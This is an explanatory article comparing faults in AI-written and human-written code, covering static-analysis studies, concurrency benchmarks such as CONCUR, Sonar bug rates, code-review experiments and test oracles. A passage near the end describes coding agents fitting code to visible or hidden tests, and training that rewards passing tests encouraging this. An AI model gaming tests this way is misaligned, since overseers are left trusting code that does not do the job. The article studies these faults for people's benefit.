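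This supports the idea that machine code is more conventional, though the comparison favours that result. For Python, it sets each individual model against the combined contributors to 12,632 projects. Any single programmer would probably look more predictable than thousands taken together. A fairer test would compare one model with one prolific person.

Predictability was also related to faults slightly differently in human and machine code. Among human functions of similar length, less predictable code had slightly more warnings, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder in Python, the correlations were −0.18 and −0.14, so more predictable code had somewhat more warnings. This fits the claim that machine errors occur in different places from human ones. But the effect is weak, and much of it comes from empty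 classes and unused parameters, which a reviewer can easily see.

Complexity is also of little help in finding the faults. In human Java code, functions with more branches had more warnings, with a correlation of 0.49, but this fell to 0.13 once the researchers controlled for function length. Longer functions have more places for faults, whether a person or a machine wrote them. For security weaknesses, no measure of structure had a correlation above 0.21 after the same adjustment.

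### A newer model

Some of these differences may be specific to the models of 2023 and 2024. Improta and colleagues checked this with Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. They selected 27,346 tasks on which at least two of the earlier models had each triggered three or more findings and shared a type of defect or weakness. They then drew 200 of these in each language and asked Claude for one answer to each.

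Claude's functions were nearly as long as the human versions in Python and Java, and about four-fifths as long in C. Across the 600 tasks, its code triggered 933 defect warnings, compared with 947 for the human code. The mix of defect types was also similar, without the excess boilerplate found in the older models' code. This is a strong result for Claude because the team had chosen tasks on which models did badly. It also suggests that the unused arguments were specific to certain models, and perhaps to a certain way of prompting them.

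Claude's code and the human code differed more in security. Semgrep found a weakness in 30.2% of Claude's answers and 22.7% of the human functions, and the gap was clearest in Python, at 28.0% against 15.5%. Command injection appeared 26 times in Claude's Python and 8 times in the human code. Race conditions appeared 18 times in Claude's C and 9 times in the human C, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight if Claude and the human programmers were equally prone to the fault. Confirming that difference would require a larger sample.

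On 62.8% of the tasks, Claude's code triggered a finding in the same class as the earlier models' code. This overlap does not establish that their errors are correlated, because there are only six defect types, and two functions can share a type without sharing a mistake. The tasks may also make certain faults more likely. For example, any author asked for a function that runs a system command could introduce a command injection vulnerability. Calculating the same figure for the human functions would show how much of the overlap comes from the tasks.

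### Errors sorted by hand

Automatic tools can only find faults that match their rules, so some researchers have read faulty machine code and classified the errors themselves. One early classification, which Gao and colleagues drew on for their own, covers 333 bugs from the now-obsolete models CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex. Programming teachers would recognise five of its ten patterns: misread tasks, syntax errors, silly mistakes, missed corner cases and inputs of the wrong type. The other five seem more characteristic of models.

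A hallucinated object is something the code uses but nobody has defined:

`return round_to_pence(total)`

The name is sensible, but if neither Python nor the shop's program contains a function called `round_to_pence`, the program crashes when it reaches this line. A wrong attribute is similar, except that the object exists and the requested part of it does not:

`count = orders.length`

This works for a list in JavaScript. In Python the programmer has to write `len(orders)`.

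Incomplete generation leaves the job unfinished, sometimes in a form that the language accepts:

```
def average_order(orders):
    total = sum(orders)
    # Divide by the number of orders
```

The last line is a comment, which Python ignores, so the function adds up the orders and returns nothing. Code can also follow the wording of a request too closely. If the request includes an example with three items, the model may write a function that adds exactly three:

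`return prices[0] + prices[1] + prices[2]`

The opposite problem is code that the request never asked for. Suppose the shop wants its customers' names in alphabetical order and the model writes this:

`return sorted(set(names))`

`set` removes duplicates, so two customers called Anna become one. Somebody may have thought this was helpful, and a test with five different names would pass. The invented function and the wrong attribute, by comparison, fail the first time their lines run, so they are much less likely to remain in the code unnoticed.

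The classification includes no human-written code for comparison, so it cannot show that any pattern is unique to machines. People who switch between languages also write `orders.length` in Python, and people who have just learned about sets may remove duplicates without asking. People often stop halfway too, although they usually know that the work is unfinished.

Of the 126 studies in the review by Gao and colleagues, 106 reported functional bugs and 75 reported stability bugs, a group that also includes slow code and poor maintainability. Syntax errors appeared in 61 studies, problems with memory, files and other system resources in 37, and faults in test code in 12. Among the studies with functional bugs, 81% described mistakes of meaning or logic. These figures count studies rather than bugs, so a study that found syntax errors counts once, however many it found.

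The figures also depend on what researchers chose to study. Models from the GPT family appear in 108 of the 126 studies, and Claude Code appears in one. Half the studies use existing public datasets, and one of the most popular, HumanEval, has incorrect test cases and faulty reference solutions. Gao and colleagues see signs that simple errors become rarer in newer models while logic errors persist, but they warn that the oldest and newest models have been studied too little for a firm comparison.

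### Invented packages

Hallucination can extend beyond a single function to whole packages, the ready-made bundles of code that programmers often download by name from a public collection. Gao and colleagues list several studies in which models wrote code that imports packages that do not exist. Usually the installation fails and the programmer notices, but an attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name. If a model tends to invent the same name for many users, the attacker needs to register it only once to target them all.

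People face a related risk when they mistype the name of a real package, and attackers have long registered common misspellings. A careful reader or a tool can compare a misspelling with the real name it resembles, but a name invented by a model may reasonably describe what the programmer needs and have no obvious original.

The two large comparisons could not show how much more often models than people write imports that fail, the fault most often called peculiar to machines. Because they examined each function in isolation, they excluded the Orthogonal Defect Classification category that covers packages, along with Pylint's warning about failed imports.

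### New kinds or new proportions

Gao and colleagues conclude that most categories of bug in machine-written code also occur in human code, and they treat hallucination as a cause of bugs rather than a separate category. That seems right for calls to missing functions, which people also write. Invented packages are the strongest candidate for a distinct kind of error, because a model can invent a plausible name that resembles no real package, and may give other users the same name. Even then, the difference is in how the error arises and spreads, since the faulty line looks like any other failed import.

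There is stronger evidence that the proportions of different errors vary. Unused parameters, leftover debugging lines and command injection were more common in the code of some models, and buffer overflows were more common in human C. But models often differed more from each other than from people, so knowing only that code is machine-written is not enough to predict which faults it will contain. DeepSeek-Coder had more than twice as many defective Java functions as Qwen2.5-Coder, while ChatGPT was within 3% of the human total.

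Static analysis is also biased toward this answer, because its rules describe known patterns, drawn from code written mostly by people. A new kind of fault would match no rule and so would not appear in any of the tables. The shop's wrong comparison sign would also be missed, because `total > 50` would be correct for a different offer.

The small size of the samples is a more basic obstacle to finding timing faults. The average function had between 6 and 26 lines, depending on the language and the author, but the two pieces of code in a race condition may be in different functions or files. In the MySQL crash that Lu and colleagues described, for example, if one function checked the status message and another cleared it, each could look correct to a tool that read only one of them.

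## Experiments with concurrent programs

Researchers can avoid the problem of short, isolated functions by asking models for whole programs that must use several threads. In *CONCUR*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) did this with 23 language models and 115 Java programming problems. They checked the programs with a tool that searches systematically for harmful interleavings, instead of running each program a few times.

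The team drew 43 of the problems from *Java Concurrency in Practice*, a standard textbook. One problem is to write a counter that several threads can safely increase, and another is to write a tracker that records where vehicles are. To enlarge the set, they had Google's Gemini write variations and kept the 72 that passed a manual check. These came from only 24 of the original problems, three from each, so 96 of the 115 problems belong to 24 families of four. A model that fails one version of a problem may well fail the other three, so the benchmark provides less independent evidence than its size suggests.

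Each request was for a complete Java program that used a small, specified number of threads, no external libraries, and a `main` method, where the program starts. The models could not compile or run their code before submitting it.

### How a model checker works

A model checker explores every state a program can reach, within set limits, and reports any state that breaks a rule. A state is a snapshot of the program, including how far each thread has got, which locks it holds and what is in memory. Huang and colleagues used Java Pathfinder, a model checker that began at NASA.

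The two bank transfers that can deadlock make a small example. The first thread takes the lock on the joint account, then the lock on Anna's savings, and finally moves the money and releases both locks. The second thread does the same but takes the savings lock first. Each thread therefore has three steps, and a model checker could explore them like this:

1. It lets the first thread take the joint lock, and saves the state so that it can return to it.
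2. It lets the first thread take the savings lock. The second thread cannot start, because it needs that lock, so the first thread finishes.
3. The second thread runs through its three steps alone. Both transfers are complete and no rule is broken.
4. The checker returns to the last state in which it had a choice, when the first thread held only the joint lock. This time it lets the second thread move, and that thread takes the savings lock.
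5. Each thread now needs the lock that the other holds. Neither can move, so the checker reports a deadlock and lists the two steps that led to it.
6. If the search continues, the checker goes back to the beginning and lets the second thread start. When the first thread then takes the joint lock, the program is in the same state as in step 5, and the checker does not explore it again.

This program has 13 reachable states, and one of them is the deadlock. In ordinary use, the threads would deadlock only if both took their first lock at almost the same moment.

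Larger programs have far more states, even when the checker skips those it has already visited. Huang and colleagues therefore limited each search to paths at most ten times as long as their own solution needed. The sample configuration in their paper also has a time limit of nine seconds.

A model checker also needs rules to check programs against. The team set Java Pathfinder to report deadlocks, data races, threads that never got a turn, and uncaught exceptions, which are errors that no part of the program handles. None of these rules tests whether the program gives the right answer. A deposit that releases the lock between reading the balance and writing it could still lose Anna's £30. Java Pathfinder would detect the loss only if the program contained an assertion, a line that raises an error unless a condition holds, such as a final balance of £180. CONCUR is therefore poorly suited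 to testing Chacón Sartori's prediction that models mishandle the logic around their locks.

### Scores on CONCUR

A program passed if it compiled and Java Pathfinder reported no violation. The table shows some of the results, including the share of problems for which at least one of three attempts passed:

| Model | First attempt | Any of three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.8% | 79.1% |
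| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 82.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.6% | 61.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.6% | 12.2% |

Many of the weaker models' programs did not compile, so the lowest scores are little evidence of how well those models use threads. In a sample of 125 programs that failed to compile, 71% had syntax errors.

The higher figures for three attempts are useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is correct. A team could do that with a model checker, but with only ordinary tests it might see all three programs pass and choose the one with a rare deadlock.

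Resemblance to a known solution is also a poor guide to whether a program is correct. Huang and colleagues used a measure called CodeBLEU to score how closely each program matched their own solution. Zephyr 7B, a small model, averaged 0.53 and solved 4 problems, while Llama 3.3 averaged 0.51 and solved 57.

CONCUR has no single-threaded versions of its problems, so it cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from the threads. The University of Maryland's *ParEval Leaderboard* allows that comparison for some older models. StarCoder2-15B solved 61.6% of the serial tasks on its first attempt but only 23.1% of the parallel ones, which split a calculation between processors.

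### Thread-safe classes with only one thread

Some of the programs in CONCUR used classes designed for many threads but started only one. Huang and colleagues give the example of a vehicle tracker that stores locations in a `ConcurrentHashMap`, a table that several threads can safely use at once. Its `main` method records the locations of two vehicles, then ends without starting another thread. The researchers inspected 23 single-threaded programs and judged that 19 were designed for access by several threads. They suggest that models often write code designed for concurrency but leave out the part that would make it run concurrently.

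A simpler explanation may be that the textbook contains mostly fragments, which the researchers had to complete before running them. A model that had learned from such fragments might write a class like the tracker and add a minimal `main` method because the request called for one. The program fails the task, but the class might be what a programmer needs in a real project, where other code starts the threads.

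With only one thread, however, Java Pathfinder has no interleavings to explore. To update a location, the tracker checks that the vehicle is in the table and then, in a separate step, stores the new location. This is safe because the program has no way to remove a vehicle. If somebody later added a removal operation, a thread could remove a vehicle between the two steps and the update would put it back, which would be an atomicity violation. The table's `replace` operation avoids this by checking and storing in a single step.

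### Errors in the scoring

Across all 23 models, 829 programs passed on the first attempt. Huang and colleagues read a random sample of 115 and found that 9 were wrong. Four passed the wrong values between threads, two ended threads improperly, two had threads that did not interact, and one had incomplete classes. In one program, two threads were supposed to share an object but each created its own, so neither could overwrite the other's changes.

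Finding 9 errors in a sample of this size is consistent with a true error rate of roughly 4% to 14%. If 8% of GPT-5's passing programs were wrong, its score would fall from 77% to about 71%, although stronger models may make fewer such errors.

The researchers describe no similar check of the programs that failed, and some of those may have been correct. When Java Pathfinder crashed or ran out of resources, they counted the result as the model's error because the tool could handle their own solution to the same problem. But a correct program might use a part of Java that the tool does not support. Such crashes account for 15 of Claude Opus 4.1's 37 failures and 4 of GPT-5's 26. If all of those programs were correct, the two models would be tied at 93 of the 115 problems solved.

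The paper's example of a deadlock is also doubtful. The error report shows two threads from a thread pool, a group of threads that a program keeps ready for new tasks. Both are waiting for a task to arrive in a queue, as idle pool threads do, and neither appears to need a lock that the other holds. The program had probably finished its work without closing the pool. This is a real fault, because the program would never exit, but it would probably happen on every run and be easy to notice. The report lists 26 states along a path of 26 steps, so the checker seems to have found the problem in the first thread ordering it tried.

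It is unclear how many of the other reported deadlocks are similar. The paper's summary of errors is also unreliable. It gives a total of 214 uncaught exceptions, but the figures for the individual models add up to 97. For one model, it lists 123 of 115 programs as failing to compile.

The figures for individual models are only a rough guide. They show race conditions or deadlocks in 8 of GPT-5's programs, 12 of Claude Opus 4.1's and 11 of Gemini 3 Pro's, but they account for only 28 of Gemini's 39 failures. For all three models, uncaught exceptions were more common than race conditions. So even on tasks designed to test concurrency, many failures were not clearly timing faults.

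### Concurrency warnings per million lines

Sonar, which sells the static analysis tool SonarQube, publishes results for many more tasks. It gives each model about 4,440 Java tasks and checks the answers against SonarQube's rules. As Sonar explains, about 3,900 of the tasks derive from open-source projects, and only the remaining, simpler ones come with tests. Carlsen-Phelan, in *GPT-5.5’s biggest blind spot*, gives these rates for concurrency bugs, which here means places where the code matched one of the tool's concurrency rules:

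| Model | Concurrency bugs per million lines | Average lines per bug |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 69 | about 14,500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 129 | about 7,800 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking | 133 | about 7,500 |
| GPT-5.5 | 170 | about 5,900 |
| GPT-5.1 High | 241 | about 4,100 |
| GPT-5.2 High | 470 | about 2,100 |

"High" and "Thinking" refer to reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it gives its answer.

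These rates depend on how often a model uses threads as well as how well it uses them. A model that never starts a thread or takes a lock will have hardly any concurrency bugs. Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest rate in the table, but it scored below GPT-5 on CONCUR, where every task required threads. The contrast is clearer for GPT-4o, an older model. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler, 2025), an earlier Sonar study, attributed 1.73% of GPT-4o's 406 bugs to concurrency, which is about 7 bugs in 210,000 lines, or 33 per million. Yet GPT-4o solved fewer of the CONCUR problems on its first attempt than GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 3 Pro. A fairer rate would count bugs per program that uses threads, or per lock.

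Sonar also has a commercial interest in showing that models leave faults for its product to find, and its posts recommend automated checking. However, the company publishes results that favour the models, including falls in other types of bug. As with Pylint's warnings, a match with a rule does not confirm that the code fails.

### Double-checked locking

One of Carlsen-Phelan's examples is a mistake called double-checked locking. Suppose that the shop's website needs a price list, which is slow to load. The program should create the list when a customer first needs it and then use the same list for everyone. A model might write this:

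```
private static PriceList prices;

static PriceList getPrices() {
    if (prices == null) {
        synchronized (Shop.class) {
            if (prices == null) {
                prices = new PriceList();
            }
        }
    }
    return prices;
}
```

In Java, `null` means that a variable refers to no object, and `synchronized` makes a thread take a lock before it runs the code inside the braces. The first check lets threads skip the lock once the list exists. The second check prevents two threads that both pass the first check from each creating a list.

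The code looks careful, but creating an object takes several steps. The computer sets aside memory, fills in the prices and stores a reference to the object in `prices`. Java may change the order of these steps if the thread that performs them cannot tell the difference. Another thread can, as in this order of events:

| First thread | Second thread |
|---|---|
| finds no list and takes the lock | |
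| sets aside memory for the list | |
| stores a reference to it in `prices` | |
| | finds that `prices` is not `null` and skips the lock |
| | reads a delivery charge of £0 |
| fills in the real prices | |

The lock does not help because it protects only threads that take it, and the second thread never does. The function always works with a single thread, so a test would have to run several threads and catch the short interval between storing the reference and filling in the prices, on a machine where the steps happen in that order.

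Carlsen-Phelan recommends making every thread take the lock. Programmers adopted the double check because locks were once slow in Java, but locks are now much faster. Declaring the variable `volatile` also works in current versions of Java, because it stops other threads from seeing the reference before the object is complete.

*The "Double-Checked Locking is Broken" Declaration* explained this mistake in 2000, long before language models wrote code. By then, double-checked locking was widely taught as a way to speed up programs. Models have probably learned it from people's code, which may still contain many copies.

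Carlsen-Phelan describes two other mistakes with locks. One is to use a common value such as `Boolean.FALSE` as the lock. Java keeps one copy of that value for the whole program, so unrelated pieces of code can end up waiting for each other. The Python mistake that Pylint found in ChatGPT's code was the reverse, because each thread created its own lock.

The other mistake is to pause while holding a lock. Suppose a thread takes the lock on an order and checks every 200 milliseconds whether the customer has paid. If it waits with `sleep`, it keeps the lock. The thread that records the payment may need the same lock, and then neither can continue. Java's `wait` releases the lock during the pause. Both versions work in a test where the payment has already arrived.

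### Reasoning and the share of concurrency bugs

Sonar's *How Reasoning Impacts LLM Coding Models* (2025) compares four settings of GPT-5, which differ in how much reasoning the model does before it answers:

| Reasoning | Concurrency share of bugs | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 20.0% | 490,010 |
| Low | 27.4% | 561,325 |
| Medium | 35.1% | 611,112 |
| High | 38.3% | 727,154 |

Concurrency's share of all bugs can rise even if the number of concurrency bugs doesn't. Suppose the code written with minimal reasoning contained 100 bugs, 20 of them in concurrency. If the code written with high reasoning also had 20 concurrency bugs but only 32 others, concurrency's share would rise to 38%. Because the model wrote 48% more code with high reasoning, the number of concurrency bugs per line would fall by about a third.

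Some of the other bugs probably became rarer. Mistakes in control flow, such as branches that can never run, fell from 24% of bugs to 13%. But if the number of concurrency bugs had stayed the same, the number of other bugs would have had to fall by 60% while the amount of code grew by nearly half. An increase in concurrency bugs seems more likely, though the post does not give the number of bugs at each setting.

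Sonar suggests that with more reasoning, the model attempts more complex solutions that use several threads. That would increase concurrency bugs even if the model handled each thread as well as before. Using threads could be a needless risk unless the task needed the extra speed. Sonar could test this explanation by counting the programs that use threads at each reasoning setting.

### Models released since mid-2026

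For some newer models, Sonar has published enough to calculate the number of bugs as well as the rate. Carlsen-Phelan and Sarkar, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra*, compare two versions of GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 on the same tasks and at the same reasoning setting. Sonar also compares Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8. Multiplying each rate by the amount of code gives the approximate totals in the last column:

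| Model | Concurrency bugs per million lines | Lines of code | Concurrency bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 165 | 702,720 | 116 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 352 | 750,198 | 264 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 350 | 617,132 | 216 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 105 | 391,456 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 205 | 916,813 | 188 |

The number of concurrency bugs rose even as the models solved more of the tasks that had tests. Claude Opus 5 passed 88.6% of these tasks, up from 82.9% for Opus 4.8, and its overall bug rate fell by 14%, but its rate of concurrency bugs nearly doubled. Because it also wrote 2.3 times as much code for the same tasks, it produced more than four times as many concurrency bugs in total. The total matters more than the rate to a team that has to check the answers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, concurrency accounts for 187 of the 220 extra bugs per million lines.

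The rates have both risen and fallen between versions, so they do not establish that models are getting steadily worse at concurrency. In OpenAI's series, the rate rose from 241 for GPT-5.1 High to 470 for GPT-5.2 High, fell to 170 for GPT-5.5 and then doubled for GPT-5.6. In Anthropic's series, Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 133. Sonar's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives 157 for Opus 4.6 and 131 for Opus 4.7, and the rate then fell to 105 for Opus 4.8. The reasoning settings differ between some of these versions, and Sonar updates its leaderboard, so small changes may mean little. A team can't assume that a newer model with better test scores will produce fewer concurrency bugs.

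### Familiar mistakes

None of the concurrency faults that Sonar or Huang and colleagues describe is clearly a new type of error. People wrote double-checked locking before models did. They also forget to close thread pools, and they give each thread its own copy of an object that the threads should share. A class written for several threads but used by only one is a more unusual response to a request for a concurrent program, but it closely resembles a textbook fragment.

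CONCUR was more likely than Sonar to find unfamiliar errors, because a model checker can detect a deadlock whatever code causes it, while SonarQube matches known patterns. But Huang and colleagues sorted the failures by outcome, such as deadlock or exception, and did not trace every timing fault to its cause. They have published their data and tools, so other researchers could classify the faulty programs by the two patterns that Lu and colleagues found in human code, and examine more closely any that fit neither.

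Neither source can show whether models make these mistakes more often than people, because neither has a human control group. GPT-5's 77% might be better or worse than a professional programmer would manage in one attempt, without compiling or running the code. Researchers could find out by giving programmers the CONCUR problems under the same conditions. Sonar may have an easier way, because most of its tasks derive from open-source projects. It could run the same rules on the original code, provided that people wrote it.

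## Experiments on reviewers, tests and second opinions

Most teams look for faults in a program by testing it and having someone read it, and a few compare it with a second version written separately. Each check relies on an assumption about how authors make mistakes, and that assumption may be false for models.

### Programs that are nearly right

In 1978, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward set out two ideas about testing. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write code that is correct or almost correct, so a faulty program usually differs from a correct one by a few small slips. The coupling effect is that tests that catch small slips also catch most of the larger faults.

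Mutation testing relies on both ideas to measure how good a set of tests is. As *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) explains, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with a small mistake of the sort a competent programmer might make. It then runs the tests on every copy. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant, and any mutant that survives is a mistake the tests would miss.

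The shop's free delivery rule can serve as an example, this time in its correct form:

`if total >= 50: delivery = 0`

Suppose the tests try a basket of £20, which should pay for delivery, and one of £60, which should not. The table shows what happens to four mutants, first with these two tests and then with a third test of exactly £50:

| Mutant | Tests of £20 and £60 | With £50 added |
|---|---|---|
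| `total <= 50` | killed | killed |
| `total == 50` | killed | killed |
| `total > 50` | survives | killed |
| `total >= 51` | survives | killed |

The tester can see from the surviving mutants that the £50 test needs to be added, and that test would also have caught the original fault. No test can kill a mutant that behaves exactly like the correct program. If every price were in whole pounds, `total > 49` would be such a mutant, and somebody might spend time looking for a test to kill it.

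In *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis*, Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021) tested the hypothesis by trying to recreate real bugs through chains of small mutations. A short chain means that the program was almost correct. They concluded that the hypothesis seems to be true, but that mutation testing lacks some of the changes needed to imitate real bugs.

Nobody appears to have repeated this exercise with machine-written code. Some of the machine faults described earlier would need only a short chain. For instance, `sorted(set(names))` is one function call away from correct. The function that adds exactly three prices is further away, because it solves a narrower problem than the one requested. Even so, a single test with four prices would expose it. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024), the source of the ten-pattern classification, describes most of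 the patterns as unlike human bugs, but an unfamiliar fault can still be small. Only a measurement like Stein and colleagues' would show how far the faulty code is from correct.

Mutation testing has two weaknesses, whether a person or a model wrote the code. First, a tool can change only code that exists, so it cannot reveal a missing input check. Improta and colleagues suspected models of leaving out such checks. Second, tests can miss timing faults. Removing the lock from the bank's program is a very small mistake, but the resulting mutant may lose a deposit too rarely for the tests to kill it. A team could therefore kill every other mutant and still know very little about whether its locks work.

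### Telling right from wrong

A reviewer must judge code by reading it, without a list of mutants. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written about the functions' results. Each participant judged ten assertions, some right and some wrong.

Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions but also 51% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in their judgements of both, at roughly 4 out of 5. They weren't simply guessing, since they accepted correct assertions more often, but they leaned towards acceptance, which is more dangerous in a reviewer than leaning towards rejection.

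One of the paper's examples shows how easy such a mistake is to miss. A function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The model's assertion compares only numbers with different values, when it should compare numbers in different positions. For the list `[3, 3]`, the function correctly returns true because the two numbers are equal, but the assertion ignores that pair and raises an error.

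Plain-English explanations gave no overall benefit. Poor explanations led to worse judgements than accurate ones, yet they raised confidence to 4.25, compared with 3.99 when there was no explanation. This counts against proposals to have people approve a model's summary of its code instead of the code itself. However, the experiment included no assertions written by people, and participants might have done just as badly with those.

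*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) tested whether code complexity and the stated author affect reviewers' decisions. Its 385 participants reviewed a code change and decided whether to accept a proposed revision, labeled as the work of a person or of AI. They accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, alone or in combination with complexity.

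### What a label changes

Labels could be useful because people often cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote a piece of code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 laboratory study in which 28 developers could not reliably recognise machine-written fragments. The question is whether reviewers who know which it was find more faults.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. They showed each label to only some participants, so any difference in how a passage was reviewed came from the label, not the code.

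Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a complicated passage of 25 lines, but made little difference on very short passages. The jumps between the points where their eyes rested were the same length with or without the label. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming, so Khojah and colleagues concluded that participants spent more time on labelled code but did not read it more thoroughly. Jump length is an indirect measure, because someone who thinks for longer about the same line may still notice more. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not count how many the participants found.

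Fourteen participants used the prompt, which the label included. Some treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it. The prompt may be the most useful part of the label because it gives the reviewer a rough specification. Knowing that a model wrote the code doesn't help the reviewer work out what the code should do.

In a much larger experiment, reported in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code, with labels that varied at random. Labelling the author as an AI user made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or of the author. Engineers did rate the same code as better, more readable and more secure when it appeared to come from a senior colleague. Almost all the participants used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues contrast their result with a study at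 a Chinese technology company, where reviewers who had not adopted AI rated people who used it as less competent.

This experiment collected ratings and did not set out to measure how many of the planted faults each label helped people find. Some participants left no comments even on code that contained planted faults, and the researchers eventually required at least one comment. The missing comments may reflect the experimental setting more than how people review code at work.

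None of these experiments compared matched faults from people and models, so they give no direct evidence that machine faults are harder to spot. They do suggest that telling reviewers to take extra care with machine-written code may slow them down without making them better at finding its faults.

### Does tidy code hide its faults?

Programmers often say that machine-written code looks so polished that they stop checking it for mistakes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) collected many such remarks from online discussions and built a theory from them that polish leads programmers to read code less closely and so miss faults. But other programmers said they read every line of AI code with suspicion. The paper proposes its theory for others to test.

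An earlier eye-tracking study, cited by Khojah and colleagues, gives this some indirect support. People spent less time looking at code with less nesting, which is a common feature of tidy style, but logic errors did not change how long they spent reading. If people look less closely at tidy code, and errors don't make them look longer, they are more likely to miss an error in tidy code.

Wrong code may also be less tidy, which would help the reviewer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) compared model solutions that passed every test with solutions that passed a standard set of tests but failed a fuller one. The faulty solutions were less readable and, for example, broke a requested naming convention more often. A newer model might follow the convention whether or not its logic was right. A proper test of whether untidiness helps reviewers would give them the same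 fault in a tidy and an untidy version of the same program.

### Tests that copy the fault

Many teams ask the model that wrote the code to write its tests too. A test consists of an input and an expected result, and testers call the source of the expected result the oracle. Suppose a model reads the shop's faulty line, `if total > 50`, and writes a test for a basket of exactly £50. If it works out the expected result from the code, the test will require a delivery charge. The test will pass and increase the share of code that the tests cover. If somebody later corrects the line to `>=`, the test will fail, wrongly suggesting that the correction introduced a bug.

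*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found signs of this behaviour. When the researchers gave a model faulty code, it became worse at recognising correct assertions. In one case, it rejected a correct assertion and gave the faulty code's result, −2, as the expected answer. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) summarises research in which tests that models generated from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, compared with 25% otherwise.

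The obvious remedy is to write the tests from the requirements without looking at the code. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) tried this with five models and ten real bugs from a Java library. The expected results in the tests matched the requirements more closely than they did the faulty code. But the researchers wrote each requirement by hand after comparing the faulty code with its correction. Every requirement therefore described exactly the behaviour that had gone wrong, which a real team would not know in advance.

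Mutation testing doesn't solve this problem and can disguise it. Suppose a tool removes `set` from the line `sorted(set(names))`. The mutant survives until somebody adds a test with two customers called Anna. A person writing that test has to decide whether the list should contain one Anna or two, and will probably discover the fault. If a model instead writes the test by running the code, the test will expect one Anna. It will kill the mutant and raise the mutation score, but it will also fail if someone later fixes the fault.

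People also write tests that agree with their own mistakes. Someone who wrongly believes that the offer starts above £50 will put that belief into both the code and the test. But many organisations ask a second person to write important tests, whereas a coding agent often writes the code and the tests in the same session, with the faulty code already in its context.

### Passing the tests without doing the job

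Even tests with correct expected results let many faulty programs through. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports on programs that twelve models, most of them small or fairly old, wrote for 224 contest problems. Of the programs, 40.2% passed every test, and another 19.0% passed three basic tests but failed at least one of the others. A team with only the basic tests would have accepted both groups, and about a third of those programs would have been wrong.

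Running more tests catches more errors, but can still miss rare ones. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) accepted 48 agent-written programs that had each passed 200 random tests. When they ran the programs on a million inputs, 21 of the 48 failed at least once, most of them on a few hundred inputs. By the formula used earlier for timing faults, a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. A 95% chance of catching it would require about 7,200 tests.

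These programs passed because the tests were weak. The problem gets worse when a model keeps trying until it passes. Suppose that on a hard task 2% of a model's attempts are correct and 4% are wrong but pass the tests. A single attempt has a 6% chance of passing, so the team will probably see a failure and know that the task is too hard. With 50 attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 95%, but the first program to pass is still twice as likely to be wrong as right, so the team will probably accept a faulty program without knowing it. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* found that most wrong solutions that passed the tests contained logic errors or mishandled edge cases.

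An agent that can read the tests may also fit its code to them, so that it handles the tested cases and little else. Training can encourage this if it rewards a model for passing the tests and nothing checks whether the code does the job. The usual protection is to keep some tests hidden and run them only at the end. If the agent receives the results and tries again, it can fit its code to the hidden tests too.

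Even a hidden test may miss a timing fault. Like some of the Mozilla patches that Lu and colleagues studied, an agent's change may make a failure rarer without removing it, and the tests will then usually pass. An agent can make many more attempts in a day than a person, and each passing run looks like evidence that the latest attempt worked.

### Why separate authors fail together

N-version programming is meant to protect a system from any one author's mistakes. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

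Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in the 1980s why this is too optimistic. Some inputs are harder than others, so versions tend to fail on the same ones even if their authors never meet. Suppose that a fraction θ of all the versions that people might write would fail on a given input. Two versions picked at random then both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

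`P(both fail) = (mean of θ)^2 + variance of θ`

If every input were equally hard, the variance would be zero and the failures would be independent. Now suppose that each version fails half the time on the hardest 1% of inputs and never on the rest:

| | Hardest 1% | Other 99% | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 50% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Both versions fail | 25% | 0% | 0.25% |
| Both fail, if independent | | | 0.0025% |

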